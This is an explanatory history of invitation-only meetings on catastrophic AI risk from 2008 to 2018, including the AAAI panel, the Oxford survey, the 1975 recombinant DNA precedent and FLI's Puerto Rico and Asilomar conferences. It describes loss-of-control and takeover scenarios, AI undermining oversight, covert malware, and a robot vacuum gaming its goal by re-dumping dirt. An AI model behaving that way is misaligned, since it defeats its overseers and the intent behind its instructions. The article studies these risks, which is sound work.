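# Early expert meetings on catastrophic AI risk, 2008–2018: their scenarios, countermeasures and funding

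## What the early meetings were and what they were modelled on

Between 2008 and 2018, small groups of researchers met by invitation to work out how artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly wrong and how to prevent it. They met in Oxford, Puerto Rico and Arizona, and at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The meetings produced surveys, research agendas, lists of principles and written disaster scenarios. The US Department of Justice later released the 20-page briefing packet for one of them, held at Arizona State University in February 2017, so outsiders can see in some detail what the organisers asked of their guests.

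A meeting of this kind is a convening, in which the organisers choose the experts and expect a joint judgement or product at the end. An open academic conference, by contrast, lets anyone submit a paper and doesn't require participants to agree on anything. A convening can get senior people to endorse a single text, which carries weight outside the field, but organisers who choose the participants also influence their conclusions. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened an early panel of this kind. Its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members conferred by email and telephone for several months and then met in person at Asilomar at the end of February 2009.

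### Why the organisers worked with scenarios

In 2008, nobody could study catastrophic AI risk the way engineers study crashes to make aircraft safer. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI, through misuse, accident or loss of control, causes very large and possibly irreversible harm. No such harm had happened, and neither had smaller precursors. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI for malevolent purposes, though they found it easy to imagine malware that learned about people before acting against them. They wanted research on defences to begin before the first evidence of such crimes appeared.

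*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how AI had been misused in scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. Even with this evidence, the report describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Participants in the early meetings faced the same dilemma with almost no data, and they turned to scenarios.

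A scenario describes a course of events that could lead to a bad outcome. A forecast is a stronger claim that something will happen, or will happen by a given date with a given probability. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the ones before it. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and every extra detail that makes the story more vivid lowers that figure. The scenario is therefore a poor prediction, but it can still help someone looking for preventive measures, because preventing any one of the five steps stops that chain. Deciding whether to work on this chain before another still requires estimating probabilities.

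### Loss of control and the intelligence explosion

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The worry is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

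Writers in 2026 define loss of control in slightly different ways. Bengio and colleagues mean cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and they focus on systems that actively undermine human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes people passively ceding control. Both active and passive loss of control were already among the scenarios that Arizona State University's Origins Project listed in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which include one headed "Runaway Resource Monopoly" and another on "Agency, and Disempowerment". Loss of control is not the same as catastrophe. A footnote in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the narrower definition, notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end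 in extinction and that outcomes would vary in severity.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Such a scenario would require three things: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity in those systems to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. People could try to prevent it by removing any one of these conditions.

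The intelligence explosion, one hypothesised route to loss of control, is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster and faster. According to Muehlhauser, the British mathematician Irving John Good described the idea in 1959 and named it in 1965. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

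Good still wanted the machine built. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought it curious that hardly anybody outside science fiction discussed the proviso about control. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces this remark.

Good's premises imply that machines would design better machines, but not how fast they would improve. Suppose each generation brings an improvement r times as large as the one before. If r is below 1, the gains add up to no more than 1/(1 − r) times the first gain, and the process levels off. If r is 1 or more, they add up without limit. Good's passage doesn't specify r, so a person can accept every step of his argument and still expect slow or short-lived improvement. The AAAI panel as a whole doubted the hypothesis of an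 intelligence explosion, but some members wanted researchers to define the term better and distinguish its variants.

### The recombinant DNA meeting of 1975

AI researchers looked to biology for an example of scientists dealing with a danger that had not yet appeared. In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into one working molecule, called recombinant DNA. They copied these molecules by putting them into bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with disease-causing bacteria, so a new piece of DNA might spread from the laboratory into people, animals or plants with effects nobody could predict.

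Scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks of recombinant DNA. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought together a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the request (National Library of Medicine, *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*). The meeting led to a one-page letter in *Science* that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974). Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories conceded that they were judging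 "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile work.

The signatories asked scientists to stop only certain experiments, Berg says in an interview at the DNA Learning Center, *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments*, although people usually call this a moratorium on the research. Scientists universally observed the pause, though many protested.

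The letter had also called for an international meeting. It took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, government officials and many journalists. The purpose was to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what conditions.

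In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment. Experiments of minimal risk needed only the rules of an ordinary clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats, not eating or smoking, and disinfecting promptly. At the highest level, researchers would work behind air locks in rooms under negative pressure, and would change their clothes and shower on the way out. The participants also proposed a biological barrier. Geneticists could construct bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens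 and cloning DNA that contained toxin genes.

The participants called all of this provisional and recommended annual workshops to revise it. The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of biomedical research, then issued formal guidelines in 1976, and similar bodies abroad did the same.

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) reports that hundreds of millions of experiments since the 1975 meeting have produced no documented hazard to public health. He accepts that the people who saw no risk at the time turned out to be right. He calls the meeting a success because scientists won public trust and continued their research under rules they had made themselves. The precedent does not show whether a meeting can avert a real catastrophe, because on the best later judgement there was none to avert. Critics have faulted the participants ever since for leaving out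 biological warfare and the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg answers that the planned experiments were much more immediate than these questions.

### What AI researchers took from 1975, and where the likeness ends

The AAAI panel's organisers "purposefully evoked" the biologists' 1975 meeting by choosing the same conference centre, Asilomar, according to the Deccan Herald report *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose it mainly because it is a fabulous place for a reflective meeting, and secondarily for the symbolism. They took from the 1975 meeting the idea that scientists bear a social responsibility for their work, and they wanted to write something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' statement. The panel's terms of reference also included whether guidelines for AI research would be of value, according to AAAI's *Report from the Panel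 Chairs*.

The two chairs added, "However, the symbolism stops there." The biologists met during a moratorium and had to deal urgently with a specific, fast-developing technique. AI in 2009 was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace its own practitioners openly called somewhat disappointing. What urgency there was came from non-experts stirred up by books and films about a coming "singularity".

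Berg attributes the success of the 1975 Asilomar meeting above all to scientists raising the alarm about their own experiments before anyone else did. In AI, the warnings came first from outside the field, and the panel found them too alarmist, as Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. Five years on, he saw a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear.

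By then he saw two further differences from the biologists' case. Their experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment did much to reduce them. AI had no equivalent form of containment. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into the systems themselves.

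In 2004, thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, Berg predicted that an Asilomar-type conference would fail where economic self-interest and entrenched ethical conflict were involved. He did not mention AI, but Selman's slides list Google, Facebook and Baidu under "strong commercial interests" driving the field, so at least economic self-interest seems to be involved there too.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, still followed this pattern. It held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and published a set of principles afterwards. Blue and Hogan (2024) trace the conference's resemblance to the 1975 meeting and argue that FLI also adopted problematic aspects of the older model. They note that the calls for a temporary pause in AI research came after the principles. The biologists had paused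 their research before writing their rules, which gave everyone at the meeting a reason to finish them.

### The meetings in order

Some of the same people took part in several of these meetings. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, was on the scientific organising committee for the Asilomar conference, according to FLI's conference page, *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). A month later he was one of the three organisers of the Arizona workshop, where participants argued over scenarios in opposing teams, according to *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Bart Selman, the panel's other co-chair, also attended the Arizona workshop. He contributed to *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, which reports on a project at the Hastings Center, a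 bioethics institute.

| Date | Meeting | Convener | Kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks | Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford | Survey of participants' probability estimates |
| 2008–09 | AAAI panel | Eric Horvitz, as president of AAAI | Interim report by the chairs |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference | FLI | Open letter and research priorities |
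| January 2017 | Asilomar conference | FLI | Principles |
| February 2017 | Oxford workshop on malicious use of AI | Future of Humanity Institute and CSER | Report, published in 2018 |
| 24–26 February 2017 | Arizona workshop | Jaan Tallinn, Eric Horvitz and Lawrence Krauss | Six scenarios for team discussion |
| 2017–18 | Foresight Institute meetings on advanced AI | Foresight Institute | Meeting reports |
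| Later 2010s | Hastings Center project | Hastings Center | Report with recommendations |

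## The first expert assessments: Oxford 2008 and the AAAI panel of 2008–09

The two earliest meetings in the table were seven months apart and led to very different judgements about AI. At the Oxford conference, people who studied disasters of every kind guessed at the chance that AI would kill large numbers of people before 2100. The AAAI panel, made up of AI researchers, thought radical outcomes unlikely and put no figures on them.

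### The Oxford conference and its survey

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held its conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. The organisers wanted to give delegates an overview of the main risks and to bring together scholars who faced similar problems of method, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Speakers discussed asteroids, nuclear terrorism, influenza, climate change and insurance against extreme losses. Only one of the 21 lectures listed on the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* page had AI as its main subject.

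Eliezer Yudkowsky gave that lecture. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked on the long-term dangers of AI. In his abstract, in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), he warns that people may overlook intelligence as a force for good or ill because it is so hard to analyse.

In an informal questionnaire during the conference, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*) also asked participants for their best guess at the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median answers for six causes. Superintelligent AI means AI far more capable than any person, and molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom.

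| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI tied for the most likely cause of extinction, although respondents thought it less likely than any other cause in the table to kill a million people. The median for a natural pandemic killing a million people was 1,200 times the median for one causing extinction, whereas for AI it was only twice as large. Respondents seem to have thought that a superintelligent AI capable of killing a billion people could probably kill everybody. The question covered only superintelligent AI,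 so it excluded deaths from attacks that people carried out with ordinary AI software.

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt, and there are good reasons to. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably think catastrophes are more likely than most experts do, and few of the speakers worked on AI. The text of the survey report doesn't include the number of respondents, though its plots show each answer as a dot. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. For example, if four out of ten people left the AI question blank because they thought there was no risk, and the other six answered 2, 4, 5, 5, 8 and 20%, the median would be 5% without the blanks and 3% with the blanks counted as zeros.

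The researchers also suspected cognitive biases. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when the separate ways it could happen are listed (unpacking bias), and to overrate dangers that come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). Participants had just attended several days of lectures on global catastrophes, which could have made them prone to both. The 5% estimate for AI reflects the guesses of one self-selected audience, most of whom were not experts on AI.

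Respondents also disagreed over policy. Some wanted no funding for AI, nanotechnology or human cognitive enhancement. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would develop these technologies first, understand their risks and use them against other catastrophes.

On 21 July, the day after the conference, some of the speakers met British officials to discuss what governments should do. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell 2008) sets out six recommendations, on matters such as weapons-grade uranium, biotechnology and climate legislation. None concerns AI, although Yudkowsky was there. The officials planned over much shorter periods than the researchers. The Cabinet Office was about to publish a register of national risks for the next five years, and one participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not materialise even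 within fifteen. AI would have been hard to fit into such a register. The participants recommended better ways of assessing catastrophic risks, including prediction markets and "blue team/red team exercises", in which opposing groups attack and defend. The Arizona organisers applied a version of these exercises to AI in 2017.

### Who sat on the AAAI panel, and what AAAI asked of it

Horvitz worked at Microsoft and his co-chair, Selman, at Cornell University. The panel's 25 members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, all well known for their work on machine learning or robotics, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. No member of the panel had lectured at the 2008 Oxford meeting. Nineteen of the members posed for a group photograph at Asilomar, which AAAI dates to 21–22 February 2009.

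AAAI published ambitious terms of reference for Horvitz and Selman's panel. Members were to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. They were also to respond to concerns about loss of control, work out what researchers could do in advance to improve the long-term outcome, and consider whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) described the press account of the meeting as rather dull, but remarked in light of these terms that the panel was taking the matter seriously.

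Horvitz also had a more defensive reason for calling the panel. He told John Markoff, in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some statement, because people were voicing their concern about intelligent machines more loudly. He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. The panel therefore had to both investigate a possible danger and answer people whose thinking Horvitz regarded as partly religious.

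### What the three subgroups considered

The members divided the work among three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on pace, concerns and control, which dealt with the long-term fears. According to Horvitz and Selman, its members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many practical problems of building and using AI. The subgroup read earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and looked at research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, which are similar to the laws Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots but more formal.

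The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and turning their attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on.

The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Testing shows how a program behaves in the cases tested, while verification aims to prove that it will stay within stated limits in every case the proof covers, so someone must first state those limits precisely. This research is useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible, because even a scheduling program that can't improve itself may do something harmful and unforeseen.

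Milind Tambe chaired the subgroup on what the interim report calls shorter-term challenges. AAAI's page calls it "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the chairs reported no dates for any advance. Its members saw promise in using AI to protect privacy, for instance by letting companies personalise services while learning less about their customers. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and that could pass control smoothly to a person and back.

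Horvitz and Selman's discussion of malicious use was more specific than anything the panel published about loss of control, and later misuse of AI has borne out their concern. They imagined malware that would gather information through a growing number of channels and act in secret for criminals or hostile governments. To defend against it, they proposed work on security, cryptography, intrusion detection and models of users' normal behaviour.

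The subgroup on ethics and law, under David Waltz, started with systems that might one day choose a medical treatment or a military target, or advise the person who chooses. Its members asked who would be liable when such a system did something costly that nobody had foreseen. They also worried about machines that appear to care for people but have no feelings. Horvitz had built something similar himself, a voice-based system that, according to The New York Times, asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." The subgroup asked for more research on these questions and for the help of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

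### Whether the panel gave reasons for its scepticism

The subgroup that examined the danger, chaired by McAllester, wanted the outreach to include "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", but the interim report doesn't contain that rationale. Readers online soon complained that they could find nothing from the panel to justify its position. When one of them asked McAllester about it, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally would not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades.

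The closest the interim report comes to giving a reason is its remark about the disappointing pace of progress in AI. In 2009 that was a fair reason to think superhuman machines were a long way off, and few people knew the limits of existing systems better than the panel's 25 members. But Good's argument is about what happens once machines can design better machines, and the earlier pace of progress is weak evidence of how fast it would be then.

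The interim report expresses scepticism about both an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but gives no separate argument about loss of control. Doubts about an explosion don't settle whether control could be lost, because people might also cede it passively, one decision at a time. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, later distinguished a "slow, insidious course of refinement" from a faster route to uncontrollable machines.

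One of the Oxford lectures helps to explain why a missing argument matters. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference abstracts, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is then

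P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument implies that the chance of losing control of AI is 1 in 10,000. You are 90% confident in the argument, and without it you would put the chance at 5%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.0001 (0.009%) plus 0.1 × 0.05 (0.5%), or about 0.5%. That is roughly fifty times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. An outsider using the panel's judgement in this way would have to decide how far to trust its argument, and the panel had not published one.

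Without figures from the AAAI panel, it isn't clear how far the two meetings disagreed. A panellist who put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could honestly have called it a low likelihood, while a public official hearing that phrase might have imagined one in a million. A 5% chance of human extinction would justify a large research programme, and it would be odd to reassure the public with it. The panel's members may have disagreed with the Oxford respondents about the probability, or about which probabilities are worth worrying about.

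The selection of participants probably pushed the two groups' views in opposite directions. The Oxford respondents had come to hear about catastrophes. The AAAI panellists had spent their careers on AI, and the chairs report that they shared a deep enthusiasm about its future influence. Their expertise gives their view more weight than that of an audience of astronomers and nuclear specialists, but it also gave them a reason to hope the public wouldn't come to fear their field. Selman later described the general sentiment as favouring careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action".

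### A public briefing and a newspaper headline

The panel's first public account came on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman moderated a one-hour session with six other panellists, including Tambe and Waltz. The programme doesn't list McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup on control.

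Ten days later The New York Times published Markoff's article under a headline about scientists being worried. It opens with researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Further down, the article is much closer to what the chairs published in August. The researchers agreed that they were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence or of intelligence arising spontaneously on the internet.

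The article also describes what did worry the scientists. They agreed that robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would. They asked what a criminal could do with a speech synthesiser that passed for human, or with software that mined personal information from smartphones. They also discussed the jobs that self-driving cars and software assistants might take over. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out, especially about the vast amounts of data organisations were collecting on people's private lives. The headline alone gave the impression that the scientists' main fear was the one they mostly dismissed.

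Markoff reported that researchers might carry out some AI work in a high-security laboratory, a countermeasure that the chairs left out of the interim report. The idea recalls the containment rules of 1975, but his article doesn't explain which work would need such a laboratory or what the laboratory would keep from escaping. Markoff also asked Berg, who thought that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. Reassuring the public was one way to follow this advice, though in 1975 the biologists had also offered rules.

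### Critics and the missing final report

Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, attacked the advice to reassure the public. He granted that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but objected that the machines would then serve their owners, who could use them to put people out of work, invade privacy, destabilise financial markets or supply a dictator with an army of robots. He also feared that the rich would buy greater intelligence and use it to become even richer. The panel had discussed privacy and criminal use, but the interim report doesn't cover what would happen if a few people held most of the power that AI confers.

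Hibbard was bolder about timing than the panel. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, reasoning that the mind has a physical basis and that technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. This argument supports the claim that such machines can exist but not the date, for which his evidence was mainly the recent progress of neuroscience and of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

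The 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted Horvitz and Selman's interim report with replies from two readers. One of them, the AI researcher Itamar Arel, thought that the panel's caution reflected the field's frustration at waiting so long for a breakthrough. He wrote that one might come soon, probably with inspiration from neuroscience, and gave deep learning as an example of what such inspiration had produced. Deep learning uses many-layered networks of simple computing units, and most of the later advances in AI came from it. Arel wanted researchers to assume for the sake of argument that human-level AI was possible, and then ask how long people could steer it and how to keep it out of hostile hands. He warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove a "historical mistake of epic proportions".

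Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea of the singularity, was much milder. He agreed with the panel that better software and hardware for collaboration between people and machines were valuable, and considered them the most important measure for a good outcome. He also thought that nobody needed to call attention to the singularity alone, since more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

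The panel seems never to have published a final report. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that it had not yet issued one, and the 2012 reprint repeats the sentence. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel still links only to the chairs' interim report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and the newspaper article. The interim report, a few pages long, is therefore the main published account of the panel's months of discussion. It records conclusions but contains little about who disagreed or why.

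### The One Hundred Year Study at Stanford

Horvitz came to think that a single panel was the wrong way to study such questions. In early 2014 he proposed a permanent programme, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, to colleagues at Stanford University, who accepted it that June. In his memo, he traces the programme to the AAAI panel. A standing committee with changing membership would recruit a new study panel every five years. Each panel would work for about a year and finish with a final report and a public presentation. The AAAI panel had left little for anyone to check, but Stanford would keep the new panels' reports and records in a public digital archive so that later panels could check what earlier ones had expected.

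The memo proposes 18 topics, including loss of control. Horvitz asks whether such an outcome is possible, how it might come about and what research would make it less likely. He leaves these questions open, whereas the 2009 interim report had recorded general scepticism and comfort. He also develops the panel's worry about malware, imagining programs that experiment to improve their skills and then commit financial crimes unnoticed. Under safety, he asks whether a system could recognise that it doesn't know enough to act, and turn to a person for help.

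Horvitz still expected the harm from delays in using AI, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised. He wrote that researchers should address anxieties about loss of control even if these were unwarranted. One of the dangers he listed was that such anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who had served on the AAAI panel, became the first chair of the standing committee. Four of its seven members in 2015 came from the panel. Her slides from that year, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz 2015), restate the 2009 findings with a different emphasis. They mention that AI researchers disagree about loss of control, and that technical surprises such as deep learning might bring a jump in capabilities. Neither point is in the interim report. The panellists may have discussed both at the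 time, or Grosz may have been reinterpreting the earlier study in light of later events.

Grosz ended her talk with an exercise that the audience did in six groups. She asked one group to think of a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI systems in use, and then of ways researchers could make it less likely.

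## Puerto Rico 2015 and Asilomar 2017: agreed research priorities and principles

FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, six months after Stanford accepted Horvitz's proposal. It brought AI researchers together with people who had spent years warning about their work. The participants disagreed about when machines would match human intelligence and what would follow, but the conference led to an open letter that more than 11,000 people have signed. Two years later, FLI's conference at Asilomar produced 23 principles. Both texts won support because the drafters chose wording that people could accept without settling their disagreements.

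### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said the goal of its Puerto Rico conference was to identify research that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls" (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, a book by FLI's president Max Tegmark, describes the main purpose as making AI safety more mainstream.

The 11-member organising committee included Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The guests included economists, lawyers, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky from the 2008 Oxford conference. Several members of the AAAI panel also came, as did Hibbard, who had attacked the panel's calming advice.

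FLI admitted no journalists and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The usual rule lets people repeat what they hear as long as they don't identify the speaker, but FLI required the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement. Researchers had reason to be careful. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended FLI's 2017 conference, recounts one speaker's story in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). A postdoc hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Confidentiality helped such people speak, but it also prevents outsiders from tracing who changed whose mind.

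The programme had four themes: law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and its long-term future. On Sunday morning, speakers discussed whether and how people would create human-level AI. The organisers postponed all questions about its goals and ethics until a late-afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", so that participants could debate timing separately from catastrophe.

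### Why some researchers had changed their minds

Selman, co-chair of the sceptical panel of 2009, explained in slides for the late-afternoon session why working machine perception had changed so many researchers' opinions. For decades they had written programs for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that a description of the surroundings would "somehow" reach the program. Even Stanley, a successful driverless car of 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, robots could use all these older methods in ordinary houses and streets.

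The advance had also surprised the experts. According to Selman, the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on neural networks before that happened. Their surprise weakens the 2009 panel's main apparent reason for comfort, the slow pace of progress, because its members had judged the next five years poorly. It is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, since better perception doesn't show that machines can design better machines.

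Selman still listed important unknowns, such as whether machines could master commonsense reasoning. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table. Selman also reported that there was no consensus on what to do. He suggested proving that a system would stay within set limits, or building separate AI modules to monitor it while it ran.

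### The open letter and the case for research

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial". It doesn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, and its strongest word for the danger is "pitfalls". The details are in an attached research paper.

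This wording attracted people with very different opinions, because both someone who feared extinction and someone who wanted safer driverless cars could sign the letter. The signers included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, as well as Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers supported the research, but not of how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was.

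*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the attached agenda. The three wrote the first version with major input from two of FLI's local organisers, then took comments from many others, including Horvitz, Selman, Hibbard and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They called their proposals examples, so a reader could dislike some of them and still support the whole.

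"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares long-term safety research to home insurance. People insure against fire without thinking a fire likely, and a modest investment in research likewise needs only a "non-negligible" chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Few experts could confidently rule this out, the paper argues, given the record of such predictions. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The argument supports modest spending on research, but it can't establish how much to spend or whether anyone should slow down AI development, because those answers depend on how large the probability is.

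### What the research paper asks for

Part of the short-term agenda concerns economics and law. Russell and colleagues ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and who should be liable when a driverless car crashes. They also ask whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and whether anyone could enforce the ban. The technical research covers verification, validity, security and control, with short-term and long-term work in each.

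**Verification** addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" An engineer tries to prove a theorem of the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ stands for assumptions about the environment and ψ for the requirements. Programmers had already produced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. AI systems are harder to verify because they often work in environments that their designers only partly know, and because many of them learn. Statistical guarantees for learning systems exist, but useful ones tend to require enormous samples. Suppose a company wants to be 99% confident that a finished driving program fails in fewer than one in a million situations. Even if the program never fails in testing, the company needs about 4.6 million independent tests, the smallest n for which (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.01. The tests must also be typical of the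 situations the car will meet on the road.

For the long term, Russell and colleagues want ways to verify systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times, as they would in an intelligence explosion. Gödel's incompleteness theorems are an obstacle because they show that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine therefore can't straightforwardly prove that a successor with the same methods of reasoning is reliable.

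**Validity** is about whether the engineer built the right system. A verified system can still do harm if the assumptions φ are false or the requirements ψ leave out something people care about. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It could repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt. Its designers should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirements against.

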